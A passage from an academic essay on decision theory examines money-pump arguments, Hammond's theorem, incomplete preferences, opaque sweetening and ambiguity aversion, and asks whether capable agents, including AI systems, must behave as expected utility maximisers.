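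A more hostile critic thought that incomplete preferences would make the trader's job easier. If the agent has no preference between two things, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent will have no reason to object. Thornley answered that the agent can object if it remembers what it has already turned down. The critic also complained that a rock avoids domination too, by having no preferences at all, and asked for an example of something powerful that is undominated but isn't a maximiser. The request is fair, but the rock is a poor comparison because we could equally describe it as indifferent between all options.

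Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. The remaining argument uses money pumps as premises, and each pump depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses. This argument is strong against the majority committee, which has a definite preference at every step, but much weaker against the town adviser. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't automatically work against an agent with gaps in its ranking either.

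### Whether a capable agent would avoid every loss

Even if all the pumps worked, the argument would still require that capable agents avoid them, and Bales doubts that they always would. Company boards vote by majority, so they can have cyclic preferences like our committee's, but they survive in highly competitive markets. Democracies survive too, although successive governments may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Either the losses are small in practice, or these ways of deciding have benefits that outweigh them.

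A money pump harms an agent only if somebody operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods. Satisfying the axioms also offers little protection from people with bad intentions. Fraudsters usually rely on false information, and employers who exploit their workers rely on economic power. Both methods work on expected utility maximisers too.

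Protecting against these losses also has drawbacks. The effort of making preferences consistent could be better spent elsewhere. For example, a trader who doesn't understand financial markets will lose money even with perfectly consistent preferences. Exact maximisation requires an impractical amount of computation if the agent describes the world in fine detail. And an agent with cyclic preferences might not want to build a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that preferred A to C would pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent likes less.

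Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. Concern about exploitation should still push AI systems towards approximate maximisation, especially in situations that they often meet or in which somebody is likely to exploit them, though how strongly depends partly on how developers train the systems. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness, however, and suspects that the money pump works if "preference" just means a disposition to choose.

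This means we can't infer that a dialogical system has an as-if objective merely because it is competent. But that offers little reassurance to someone designing a high-stakes dialogue, where a single exploited weakness could be serious.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) reaches the same conclusion by a better route, because it needs neither an exploiter nor initial preferences. The theorem is about behaviour in decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each branch ends in a consequence. A behaviour rule β specifies, for every choice point n in a tree T, a set β(T, n) of one or more acceptable moves.

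Hammond's later restatement uses three premises. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to cover every logically possible finite tree with the given consequences. Consistency requires the agent to behave at each choice point as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem. Formally, if T(n) is the part of the tree T from n onwards, then β(T(n), n′) = β(T, n′) for every choice point n′ in that part. Consequentialism requires acceptable behaviour to lead to the same lotteries over consequences in any two trees that make the same lotteries available, even if the trees are arranged differently.

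The majority committee can't satisfy all three, even when nobody offers it a trade or takes money from it. Suppose it can either take A now or vote later between B and C. B would win the later vote, so C can't be the outcome. If instead it can take B now or vote later between C and A, C would win the vote, so A can't be the outcome. And if it can take C now or vote later between A and B, A would win, so B can't be the outcome. The three arrangements offer the same consequences, so by consequentialism the acceptable outcomes must be the same in each. No outcome is then acceptable, but the rule has to accept at least one.

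Independence follows in a similar way. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a town gets a car park, and if it doesn't get one, it can choose between a park and a library. The town could choose after the toss or commit itself beforehand. The same lotteries are available either way, so its choice must be the same. If the toss rules out the car park, consistency requires the town to choose as it would in an ordinary choice between a park and a library. The town must therefore prefer the lottery containing the park to the one containing the library exactly when it prefers the park to the library.

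Hammond proved from these premises that the agent's behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. If the ranking also satisfies continuity, meaning that small changes in the odds never make an acceptable choice abruptly unacceptable, it can be represented by expected utility.

### When what was said earlier matters

A dialogical agent can reject consistency. Suppose the town adviser must choose between the park and the library after a meeting about a swimming pool, where the adviser argued against the pool because public money should go to things people can use in winter. That reason also counts against the park, so the adviser, having given it publicly, must either apply it or withdraw it. If nobody had brought up the pool, the adviser might have chosen the park. The projects, their costs and the facts about winter are the same in both cases,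 so the difference comes from what the adviser has said, not from new information.

It is hard to argue for consistency against such an agent. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, explains that if we specify behaviour at each point without reference to earlier plans or intentions, consistency holds "by construction". That is a reasonable way to model someone who ignores the past, but a commitment store exists to prevent the parties from doing so. Taking the past into account doesn't have to lose money either, since the committee that honoured its minutes kept its dollar, while the one that considered only the options still open did not.

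Hammond replies that if an earlier resolution is ethically relevant, we should include it in the consequences, along with whether the agent honoured it. "The park, in breach of a reason given in public" then becomes a different consequence from "the park", and the adviser may again satisfy every premise. Hammond admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can extend the consequences without limit, and that it has content only once we have fixed what counts as a consequence.

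This fix creates two problems for dialogue. First, as before, a function that scores conversations along with projects falls short of an as-if collapse. Second, the proof requires an unrestricted domain, which covers every logically possible way of attaching consequences to branches, but "the park, in breach of a reason given in public" can't be the consequence of a branch on which nobody gave a reason. If the consequences contain the history, many of the trees that the proof relies on may not describe possible situations.

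Conversations can also introduce options and considerations that nobody had foreseen. Hammond illustrates this with the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, in which the sorceress Circe's advice adds new branches to Odysseus's decision tree. Hammond considers the earlier work on decision trees seriously limited because it left out such growth, and proposes cutting the tree off where the agent can't see further and putting a numerical estimate of its value there, as chess programs do with positions they can't fully analyse. The agent can then maximise over the shortened tree. This preserves a form of expected utility, but the numbers are the agent's current guesses about what the rest of the conversation will be worth. A function fixed before anyone speaks needn't predict how those guesses will change.

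### Ties and missing rankings

The completeness in Hammond's conclusion doesn't show that an agent can compare all its options. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defines two options as indifferent if both are acceptable when they are the only ones available. Since the rule must always accept something, completeness follows from this definition: for any pair, either one option is preferred or the two are indifferent. An agent that thinks two holidays equally good will accept either, and so will an agent that can't compare them and picks one arbitrarily. The definition gives both agents the same ranking.

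This came up in the discussion of Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), which summarises the 1988 paper in plain language and which Hammond called very good. One reader asked whether the theorem shows that people should have complete preferences while deliberating. Grilo agreed that it shows only that we can represent their behaviour as if they had complete preferences.

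The earlier test of slightly improving one option can distinguish the two agents. No complete and transitive ranking fitted the town adviser's choices in that test, so the adviser must violate one of Hammond's premises. Whether this leads to a loss depends on whether an adviser offered the reduced park remembers having passed over the full one.

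## Options that cannot be ranked against each other

The town adviser cannot rank either version of the park against the library, so it risks ending up with the reduced park when it could have had the full one. An agent has a preferential gap when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, and the completeness axiom excludes agents with such gaps. In symbols, indifference between X and Y means that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold, and a gap means that neither does.

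A single choice cannot reveal whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a gap between them. Gustafsson goes further in *Money-Pump Arguments*, arguing that an agent that satisfies every axiom becomes no easier to exploit if each of its indifferences is replaced with a gap. The distinction matters in practice only because an indifference ends as soon as one option gets slightly better or worse, while a gap survives at least some small changes.

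### Telling a gap from a tie

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates the difference with ice cream. Thornley sometimes chooses pistachio over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio. This is still true when the mint has chocolate chips, even though Thornley always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

No single utility function can reproduce the pattern in the town adviser's choices, because the library would have to score the same as both versions of the park, while the full park must score higher than the reduced one. Thornley attributes this failure to the representation, since the preferences themselves are ordinary.

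A traditional defence of completeness is that people do choose in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that the issue has troubled decision theorists from the start. Savage, whose theorem assumes completeness, discussed how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is complete as long as nobody both prefers X to Y and prefers Y to X. But it may not be transitive for an agent with gaps in its preferences. For example, the adviser does not prefer the park to the library, or the library to the reduced park, but it does prefer the park to the reduced park.

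This also limits what the small-improvement test can prove. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the test supports incompleteness only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. For example, suppose Gustafsson's coffee drinker now cares only about taste, and so is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. These preferences are complete but not transitive, and the resulting choices follow the same pattern as Thornley's at the ice-cream counter. Which axiom fails doesn't matter for the question of collapse, because a utility function requires both.

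The failure need not stop anyone from choosing sensibly. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the test is one of three related arguments with the same conclusion. They suggest that these arguments threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete. The adviser, for example, can pick from any list of projects one that no other project on the list beats.

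An unfinished comparison doesn't by itself show a gap in someone's preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* mentions several reasons why people fail to compare options, including lack of time and the difficulty of working out the answer. Gustafsson sets such cases aside by defining a preference as a disposition to rank two options a particular way if one compared them. By this standard, a committee that runs out of time may have complete preferences that it hasn't discovered yet, just as a pocket calculator has a method for finding sums it doesn't store. The town adviser does have a gap, because both voices have given their scores and the adviser has no means of weighing one against the other.

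### Many scales in place of one

The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, both as a description of people and as a demand on them. In his example, which Gustafsson retells, a drinker chooses between cocoa and a lottery over coffee and tea. The drinker prefers the cocoa if coffee is very likely and the lottery if tea is. In between, there may be a range of probabilities in which the drinker prefers neither, rather than an exact probability at which the preference flips. The usual way of measuring utility, which adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, then gives no single answer.

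Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, lists more than a dozen later works that drop completeness and keep the other standard axioms. Most of those that deal with uncertainty replace the single utility function with a set of them, U. The agent likes X at least as much as Y only if every function in the set agrees:

X ≽ Y exactly when, for every u in U, the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

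The town adviser's set could contain just two functions, the health scores and the learning scores. Both rank the park above the reduced park, but they differ on where the library ranks. This removes the contradiction, because neither function has to give any two projects equal scores.

The set can also contain different ways of weighing the same considerations. Suppose the two voices negotiate and agree that health should get between 40% and 60% of the total weight, and learning the rest.

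| Weight on health | Park | Reduced park | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The library still cannot be ranked against either version of the park, because it scores higher than both at one end of the range of weights and lower than both at the other. But raising the park's health score from 6 to 7 would now put it ahead of the library at every weight in the range, whereas before the negotiation even a score of 600 was not enough.

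Gaps can therefore vary greatly in size. Thornley distinguishes "locally" incomplete preferences, which a large enough change will settle, from "globally" incomplete ones, which no change will. Putting raisins in the mint would settle the ice-cream question. The original town adviser's preferences fall between the two, because extra health benefits never close the gap but raising the park's learning score from 3 to 6 does.

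The as-if claim required one function that predicts the recommendation, and a set of functions doesn't provide one, though a defender of the collapse claim might call the set a more complicated objective. The set predicts that the adviser won't pick the reduced park when the full one is available, but not whether the adviser will pick the park or the library, which is the choice the town cares about. Predicting that choice requires knowing what else goes into the decision, such as a rule for breaking deadlocks or something said in the meeting.

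### The money pump against gaps

Suppose the town owns a site with planning permission for the park. A developer offers to swap the park for the library, and then the library for the reduced park, and will keep the money saved on the smaller scheme. The adviser knows about both offers from the start. It has no ranking between the park and the library, so it might accept the first swap. It has no ranking between the library and the reduced park either, so it might accept the second. If it accepts both, the town gets the reduced park when it could have kept the full one, a loss by the standards of both voices. (An adviser that let either voice block any change would refuse the first swap, which is the idea behind committees with vetoes.)

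Gustafsson calls this design "non-forcing" and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997. The adviser's preferences allow it to accept each swap but never require it to. If the adviser stops after the first swap, the developer has only exchanged a library for a park, which may not be profitable. The majority committee in the earlier pumps had no such freedom, because at every step it definitely preferred the option that led to the loss.

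Gustafsson thinks that an agent with foresight should refuse even the first swap. Suppose the adviser accepts both swaps. The second wasn't a mistake, because the adviser doesn't consider the reduced park worse than the library. The mistake must have been giving up the full park in the first. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap was a mistake even for an adviser that then keeps the library, because that swap offered nothing the adviser preferred to the full park and made a worse outcome possible.

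This precaution defeats Chang's pump, but it makes the adviser vulnerable to another. Assume that both voices would rather the town kept its money, but that a dollar or two won't settle the matter of the park and the library. The developer now makes four offers in turn, and leaves as soon as the town accepts one:

1. The town pays $1 and keeps the park.
2. The town pays $2 and keeps the park.
3. The town takes the library free of charge.
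4. The town either keeps the park free of charge or pays $1 for the library.

The adviser reasons backwards from the last offer, where it might choose either option. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for a library it could have had for free, with no chance of an outcome it prefers to the free library, so a cautious adviser would accept. The second offer is then effectively a choice between the park for $2 and the library for free. The adviser can't rank these, so it might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for the park instead of $1, again with no chance of an outcome it prefers. So the cautious adviser accepts and pays $1 to keep a park it could have kept for free. By adding earlier rounds of the same kind, the developer can charge as much as it likes, provided that no difference in price lets the adviser rank the park against the library.

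This is a forcing pump, but it relies on the adviser protecting itself against a choice that it will control. The objection is that the adviser could refuse the first three offers and then take the free park. Gustafsson replies that being certain it will follow such a rule doesn't help an agent, because the argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. The objection would succeed if breaking the rule at the last offer were irrational. But then what the adviser could rationally choose at that offer would depend on what had happened earlier, which violates decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach should matter.

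Even supporters of completeness consider this argument weaker than the one against cycles. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson has also written *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*. The dispute about the 2022 argument is ultimately about separability.

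### A policy for agents that remember

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an adviser in Chang's pump that has given up the full park may not choose the reduced one, so it stays with the library.

The policy also works against the four offers. Once the adviser refuses to pay $1 for the park, it can't pay $2, so it refuses the second offer. It may then take the free library at the third. If it turns the library down, it can't pay $1 for it at the fourth, so it keeps the park. Either way, it gets a project for free.

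The adviser can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference, provided that it knows which offers are coming, looks ahead and has transitive preferences. Suppose it has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because the adviser prefers X to Y. Choosing Z would go against the adviser's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so an adviser that looked ahead would have taken X. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

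The policy depends on the agent's preferences being transitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. It might turn down X in the hope of getting Z, and the policy would then forbid Y and leave it with Z, although it prefers Y. A defender of gaps cannot use a money pump to rule such agents out. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences. Transitivity therefore has to come from the way the agent is made. The town adviser's preferences are automatically transitive, because if neither voice scores X below Y or Y below Z, neither can score X below Z.

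The majority committee would gain nothing from the policy. To keep both A and its dollar, it had to refuse C at the last step, even though a majority preferred C to A. An agent with cyclic preferences can escape that pump only by acting against a preference it still has, whereas the adviser only has to pick one option when its preferences would have allowed either.

The record of a dialogue is also a natural place to store the information that the policy requires. If the minutes show that the town gave up the full park for the library, anyone who later proposes the reduced park will face the objection that the town has already refused something better. The policy rules out more options as the adviser turns more down, so the adviser might eventually behave as though it could rank all the options. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether the adviser suffers losses.

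### Whether the past should count

In replies to Thornley, Gustafsson says that the objection never assumed that agents forget. Even an adviser with a complete record of past decisions has no reason to rule out the reduced park when the only other option left is the library. The full park is no longer available, and the library is not better than the reduced park. The lost chance to choose the full park is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film.

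The policy is a mild form of resolute choice that Gustafsson calls the "Conservative Approach", in which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to abandon it. Stronger forms are easier to criticise, because a plan that an agent must follow against its present preferences no longer serves its ends. If the agent instead changes its preferences to match the plan, Gustafsson counts that as a success for the money-pump argument, because the agent has had to give up the preferences the argument criticises.

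The adviser could also claim to care about the past, and so rank "the reduced park, after refusing the full one" below "the reduced park". Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. But sunk costs aren't always easy to tell apart from legitimate concerns. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although the same two outcomes are available as before. Gustafsson accepts that this preference may be rational, but explains it by fairness, since a treat that Abigail wins in a fair draw is a different outcome from one that her mother gives her on a whim.

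Participants in a public dialogue might make a similar claim. If residents gave up the full park because they were promised a library, offering them the reduced park breaks that promise, and broken promises can matter for their own sake. An adviser that refuses the reduced park only to avoid being a money pump does not have this reason. The policy therefore has some independent support where people have relied on what others said, but not in every case where Thornley applies it.

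Without that support, it is hard to show that rationality requires the policy. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) similarly concludes that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because it governs actions one at a time. But Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach is compatible with separability as long as it isn't made a requirement. When the adviser declines the reduced park and keeps the library, it isn't choosing irrationally at that moment, even by Gustafsson's standards. The charge against it concerns the earlier swap, which Gustafsson's precaution principle forbids. It is strange for an argument about avoiding losses to conclude that an agent is irrational when it ends up with nothing worse than it gave up.

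### What a designer needs

Thornley's main reply is that the dispute about rationality matters little to people who build agents. In what Thornley calls constructive decision theory, designers use simple formal conditions as training targets. They need to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and some agents plainly can. As long as designers can train agents to do this, money pumps give those agents no reason to fill the gaps in their preferences in advance.

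The rejoinder succeeds against the argument from avoiding losses. That argument is meant to predict how capable agents will behave, and it works only if gaps in an agent's preferences cause losses. An agent that follows the policy can have gaps without these losses. Gustafsson objects that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since complete preferences also prevent them. That is true, so anyone who builds an agent with gaps needs another reason to want them. Thornley's is to make agents that won't resist shutdown. But the argument from losses works only if complete preferences are the only way to avoid money pumps, and Gustafsson's objection leaves the policy as a second way.

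For an engineer, possibility is a low standard. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed resolute choice, described it as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) identifies psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem for this idea. In its model, each self chooses by a standard that ignores everything outside its own part of the decision tree. Left to themselves, such selves would obey separability, so something other than that standard has to make them cooperate.

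An adviser that looks only at the options in front of it and tosses a coin whenever it can't rank them will accept the reduced park half the time. Gustafsson's criticism suggests why this matters: nothing in the adviser's preferences between projects motivates it to follow the policy, so developers would have to train the policy in separately. The adviser must also recognise a worse version of something it refused months ago, perhaps under a new name. Thornley reports some success in training simple agents to have gaps in their preferences, but an agent could acquire the gaps without the policy and so be vulnerable to Chang's pump. A group of people who keep good minutes may do better than a single program, since any member can raise the objection.

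### Gaps and chance

So far every option has had a known result. Uncertainty creates difficulties for agents with gaps that no amount of memory will solve.

Suppose a coin toss will decide what the town builds. Under the plain scheme, the town gets the park on heads and the library on tails. The improved scheme swaps these outcomes and adds an outdoor gym to either project, which adds one point of health. It gives the same chances of better versions of the same projects, so it seems obviously preferable. Yet however the coin lands, the adviser will have to compare the improved version of one project with the plain version of the other, and it can't rank them. It therefore knows in advance that it won't prefer the result of the improved scheme.

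Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent should still prefer the improved scheme. They first argue against the idea that we may adopt in advance any attitude we are sure to have once we are better informed. For example, suppose one bet pays a larger prize on heads and another pays the same prize on tails. You should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though you are certain to prefer one of them after it.

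One could instead compare the schemes separately for each result of the toss, counting a result as neutral if the agent has no preference between what the schemes give there. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to cycles. Their example works with the adviser's three projects if a draw with three equally likely results decides between them.

| Scheme | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
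| First | Park | Library | Reduced park |
| Second | Reduced park | Park | Library |
| Third | Library | Reduced park | Park |

The adviser prefers the first scheme to the second because it brings the full park instead of the reduced one on result 1, and the adviser has no preference between them on the other two results. In the same way, the second scheme beats the third on result 2, and the third beats the first on result 3. The adviser's preferences therefore form a cycle, like those of a cyclic committee, even though each project has the same chance under all three schemes.

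Francis and Gustafsson also give a positive argument, which needs one more possible outcome, such as leaving the site derelict. Both voices consider this worse than either project. If a coin decides between the park and dereliction, the adviser has no reason to care which side brings the park, and the same goes for the library and dereliction. The next step involves four schemes based on a draw with three equally likely results.

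| Scheme | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Park | Library | Derelict |
| B | Derelict | Library | Park |
| C | Library | Derelict | Park |
| D | Library | Park | Derelict |

Each scheme differs from the one above it only by swapping dereliction with one of the projects. The adviser should therefore be indifferent between A and B, between B and C, and between C and D, and so, by transitivity, between A and D. A and D agree on result 3, so Francis and Gustafsson set that result aside by the sure-thing principle. The two schemes then differ only in which side of a coin gives the park and which gives the library, and the adviser should be indifferent to that too. It can therefore reverse the plain scheme without making it worse, and the improved scheme gives a better result than the reversed one whichever way the coin lands.

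An adviser whose voices average their scores reaches the same verdict directly. The plain scheme averages 4 for health and 4.5 for learning, and the improved scheme averages 5 and 4.5. Neither voice objects to the improved scheme, though one would object to its result once the coin had landed.

Lederman finds a problem with this kind of averaging. Suppose someone values both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. A lottery gives an even chance of gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or of gaining four oranges and losing two apples. On average the person gains one of each, so averaging favours the lottery. But the person will get one of the two results, not the average, and prefers neither to keeping what they have. Under Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to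 some possible outcome of the second, so this person cannot prefer the lottery to declining it.

The town adviser breaks this axiom too. If the options also include a community centre that scores 3 for health and 4 for learning, the learning voice objects to ranking the park above the centre, and the health voice objects to ranking the library above it. A coin toss between the park and the library averages 4 for health and 4.5 for learning, so it beats the centre on both. If the voices judge the toss by these averages, the adviser prefers it to the centre, even though it prefers neither the park nor the library to the centre.

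With complete preferences, this cannot happen under any reasonable theory, because an agent that prefers no outcome of the first lottery to any outcome of the second likes every outcome of the second at least as much as every outcome of the first. Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given some other natural conditions. Lederman also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. This theory can be combined with Francis and Gustafsson's view of opaque sweetening, since Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer the same chances of better outcomes.

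Francis and Gustafsson would keep independence and reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably take the first job, even if they didn't prefer it to either of the other two packages. They think that anyone who insists on Negative Dominance cares about overall rankings for their own sake, when what matters is the money and the holidays.

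Their reply is convincing for someone who takes many such gambles, since what they receive will be close to the average, but less so for a town that will toss the coin once. If the park wins, the learning voice can truthfully say that the community centre would have been better for learning, although it supported the toss an hour earlier. A dialogue held after the toss can therefore favour something different from one held before it, even though the scores are the same. An adviser could avoid this by accepting a gamble only if it preferred one of the possible results to the alternative, but by Lederman's theorem it would then have to give up independence or one of the other conditions. Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes completeness, so nobody can use it against such an adviser without first filling the gaps in the adviser's preferences.

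## Whether choosing fills the gaps

The town adviser has no ranking between the park and the library, but it still has to recommend something. If its recommendations always fitted a single ranking, the gaps in its preferences would not affect what it recommended. A completion is a full ranking that keeps all of an agent's existing preferences and fills the gaps. *Constructive Decision Theory* distinguishes theories that describe people's tastes, which should allow for indecision, from theories that characterise consistent choice. An adviser might therefore be undecided about the projects and still choose between them as though it ranked one above the other.

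### What can be defended and what gets chosen

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes a policymaker who chooses a policy through discussion with expert advisers and has two preference relations. Under the objective relation, f ≿ₒ g means that the policymaker could convince any reasonable person that policy f is at least as good as policy g. Under the subjective relation, f ≿ₛ g means that nobody could convince the policymaker that choosing f over g is wrong.

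The objective relation has gaps because the evidence doesn't settle every question, while the subjective relation is complete because the policymaker eventually acts. Gilboa and colleagues compare the two to criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits by default if it cannot prove guilt, but a civil court has no obvious default, so it has to find for one side even when the case is close.

All the gaps in this model come from missing information. The policymaker can say how good each outcome would be, on a single utility scale that the advisers accept, but doesn't know how likely the outcomes are. Both relations are transitive and continuous, and both rank one policy at least as high as another if it does at least as well in every circumstance. The objective relation also satisfies independence. The subjective relation satisfies it only when the third prospect mixed into both sides has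 the same value in every circumstance. Two further conditions connect the relations:

- Consistency: if f ≿ₒ g, then f ≿ₛ g. The policymaker never chooses against a case that the advisers can prove.
- Caution: if f has the same value in every circumstance, and g ≿ₒ f does not hold, then f ≿ₛ g. Without a proof that the uncertain policy is at least as good, the policymaker takes the safe one.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that these conditions hold together exactly when there is a set C of probability distributions, and a utility function u, such that

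f ≿ₒ g exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for f as for g under every distribution in C, and

f ≿ₛ g exactly when the lowest expected value of u over C is at least as high for f as for g.

The policymaker can defend a choice that every distribution supports, and otherwise judges the options by their worst cases. In the example of the town's summer fair, an indoor fair was worth 4 in the rain and 0 in dry weather, and an outdoor fair the reverse. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of rain between 30% and 60%, and the town has found a sturdier awning, so a fair under it would be worth 1.7 in any weather.

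| Plan | Value at 30% rain | Value at 60% rain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Outdoor | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Awning | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Toss a coin between indoor and outdoor | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The advisers can prove only that the coin toss beats the awning. The worst-case rule ranks all four plans, with the coin toss first and the awning second. No expected utility maximiser would share that ranking. At any single probability of rain, either the indoor or the outdoor fair is worth at least 2, so a maximiser would never prefer the coin toss or the awning to both of them.

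An agent can fill all its gaps and still not maximise expected utility. It still follows a scoring procedure, and if the set C were fixed before the meeting, talking to the advisers would only serve to work out the scores. But Gilboa and colleagues imagine the policymaker and the advisers building the objective relation as they talk, and applying Caution when they run out of arguments. They also say that two relations are too few to describe a whole dialogue.

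### Choices that others may build on

The policymaker satisfies only the weaker form of independence because some of their choices are defaults. Suppose one bet pays 1 if it rains, another pays 1 if it stays dry, and nobody knows anything about the weather. The policymaker may call the bets equal simply because they are symmetrical. An adviser then suggests mixing each bet, half and half, with the rain bet. This leaves the rain bet unchanged but turns the dry bet into one worth 0.5 on average whatever the weather, which the policymaker prefers. The adviser objects that mixing the same thing into two equal bets should leave them equal. The policymaker can answer that they never knew the bets were equal, so nobody should build a theory on that judgement.

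This exemption does not cover transitivity. If the policymaker has chosen f over g and g over h, the adviser can argue that they should choose f over h, even if both earlier choices were arbitrary. Gilboa and colleagues write that making those choices "indicates a certain commitment". This is a small example of past choices filling a gap.

Under the worst-case rule, someone who sees only the final choices can still find out where the gaps were. This is because f ≿ₒ g holds exactly when the policymaker ranks every mixture of f with a third policy at least as high as the same mixture of g with that policy. If the objective relation leaves f and g unranked, the policymaker will strictly prefer the mixture with f in some cases and the mixture with g in others. But the policymaker could also fill the gaps by picking one distribution from C and maximising expected utility with it, which Gilboa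 and colleagues allow as an alternative to Caution. The final choices would then be the same as those of someone who had believed in that distribution all along, so they wouldn't reveal the gaps.

Caution is hard to defend as a universal rule. Suppose a policy is worth 1 in every circumstance except one, in which it is worth slightly less than 0. If the advisers can't rule out any distribution, including one that makes the bad circumstance certain, Caution requires the policymaker to choose a guaranteed 0 over the policy. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution extreme and offer it as an example of how to complete a relation, but they regard Consistency as fundamental.

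The model also doesn't carry over directly to the town adviser, whose gap comes from having no way to weigh health against learning. The worst-case rule can compare values under different distributions because they are all on one utility scale. To apply it to the town, we would have to say whether 3 for learning is better or worse than 2 for health. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a gap in someone's tastes can always be redescribed as uncertainty about their own well-being. This is natural for someone hiring a car who doesn't yet know how much they will drive, but strained for a diner who knows the restaurant well and can't decide between steak and lobster.

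### What caution costs

The worst-case rule makes an agent ambiguity-averse, meaning that it prefers relying on clear evidence to relying on evidence that is hard to interpret, other things equal. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that such agents will pay for what they could have kept for free, even if their preferences are complete.

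Their argument uses two urns. One contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other contains them in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from each. A ticket pays $100 if the ball from a particular urn is a particular colour. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a red ticket on the known urn to a red ticket on the unknown one, and likewise for black tickets.

Now consider what the agent would prefer if it learned whether the two balls matched. If they match, the two red tickets pay off in exactly the same cases, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the two black tickets. If they don't match, there are two possibilities:

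- The agent no longer prefers the known urn's red ticket. Its original preference between the red tickets then disappears or reverses whatever it learns.
- The agent still prefers the known urn's red ticket. But when the colours differ, that ticket pays exactly when the unknown urn's black ticket does, and the unknown urn's red ticket pays exactly when the known urn's black ticket does. The agent must therefore prefer the unknown urn's black ticket to the known urn's. Its original preference between the black tickets then disappears or reverses whatever it learns.

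Either way, the agent prefers some ticket X to another ticket Y, but knows that it will rate Y at least as highly as X once it hears whether the balls match. A dealer can exploit this. The agent starts with X minus a small fee, which it still prefers to Y. The dealer offers to stop there for a second small fee. If the agent refuses, the dealer will reveal whether the balls match and then offer to swap the agent's ticket for Y. The agent foresees that it will accept the swap, because by then it will prefer Y to X minus a fee. Before the reveal, it prefers X minus two fees to Y, so it pays the second fee. It could have kept its ticket without paying that fee by refusing both offers.

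In effect, the agent gives something up to avoid learning something. An ambiguity-averse policymaker might do this to keep an adviser's report out of a meeting. That is awkward for a procedure that is supposed to depend on people exchanging reasons.

The argument assumes little about how the agent represents uncertainty, so it applies to the worst-case rule and many of its rivals. It does assume that preferences stay complete and transitive as the agent learns, that the agent ignores possibilities its evidence has ruled out, and that a small enough fee won't reverse a preference. Elga and Gustafsson also give a version for agents that don't look ahead. They acknowledge that someone who infers irrationality from exploitability still has many objections to answer.

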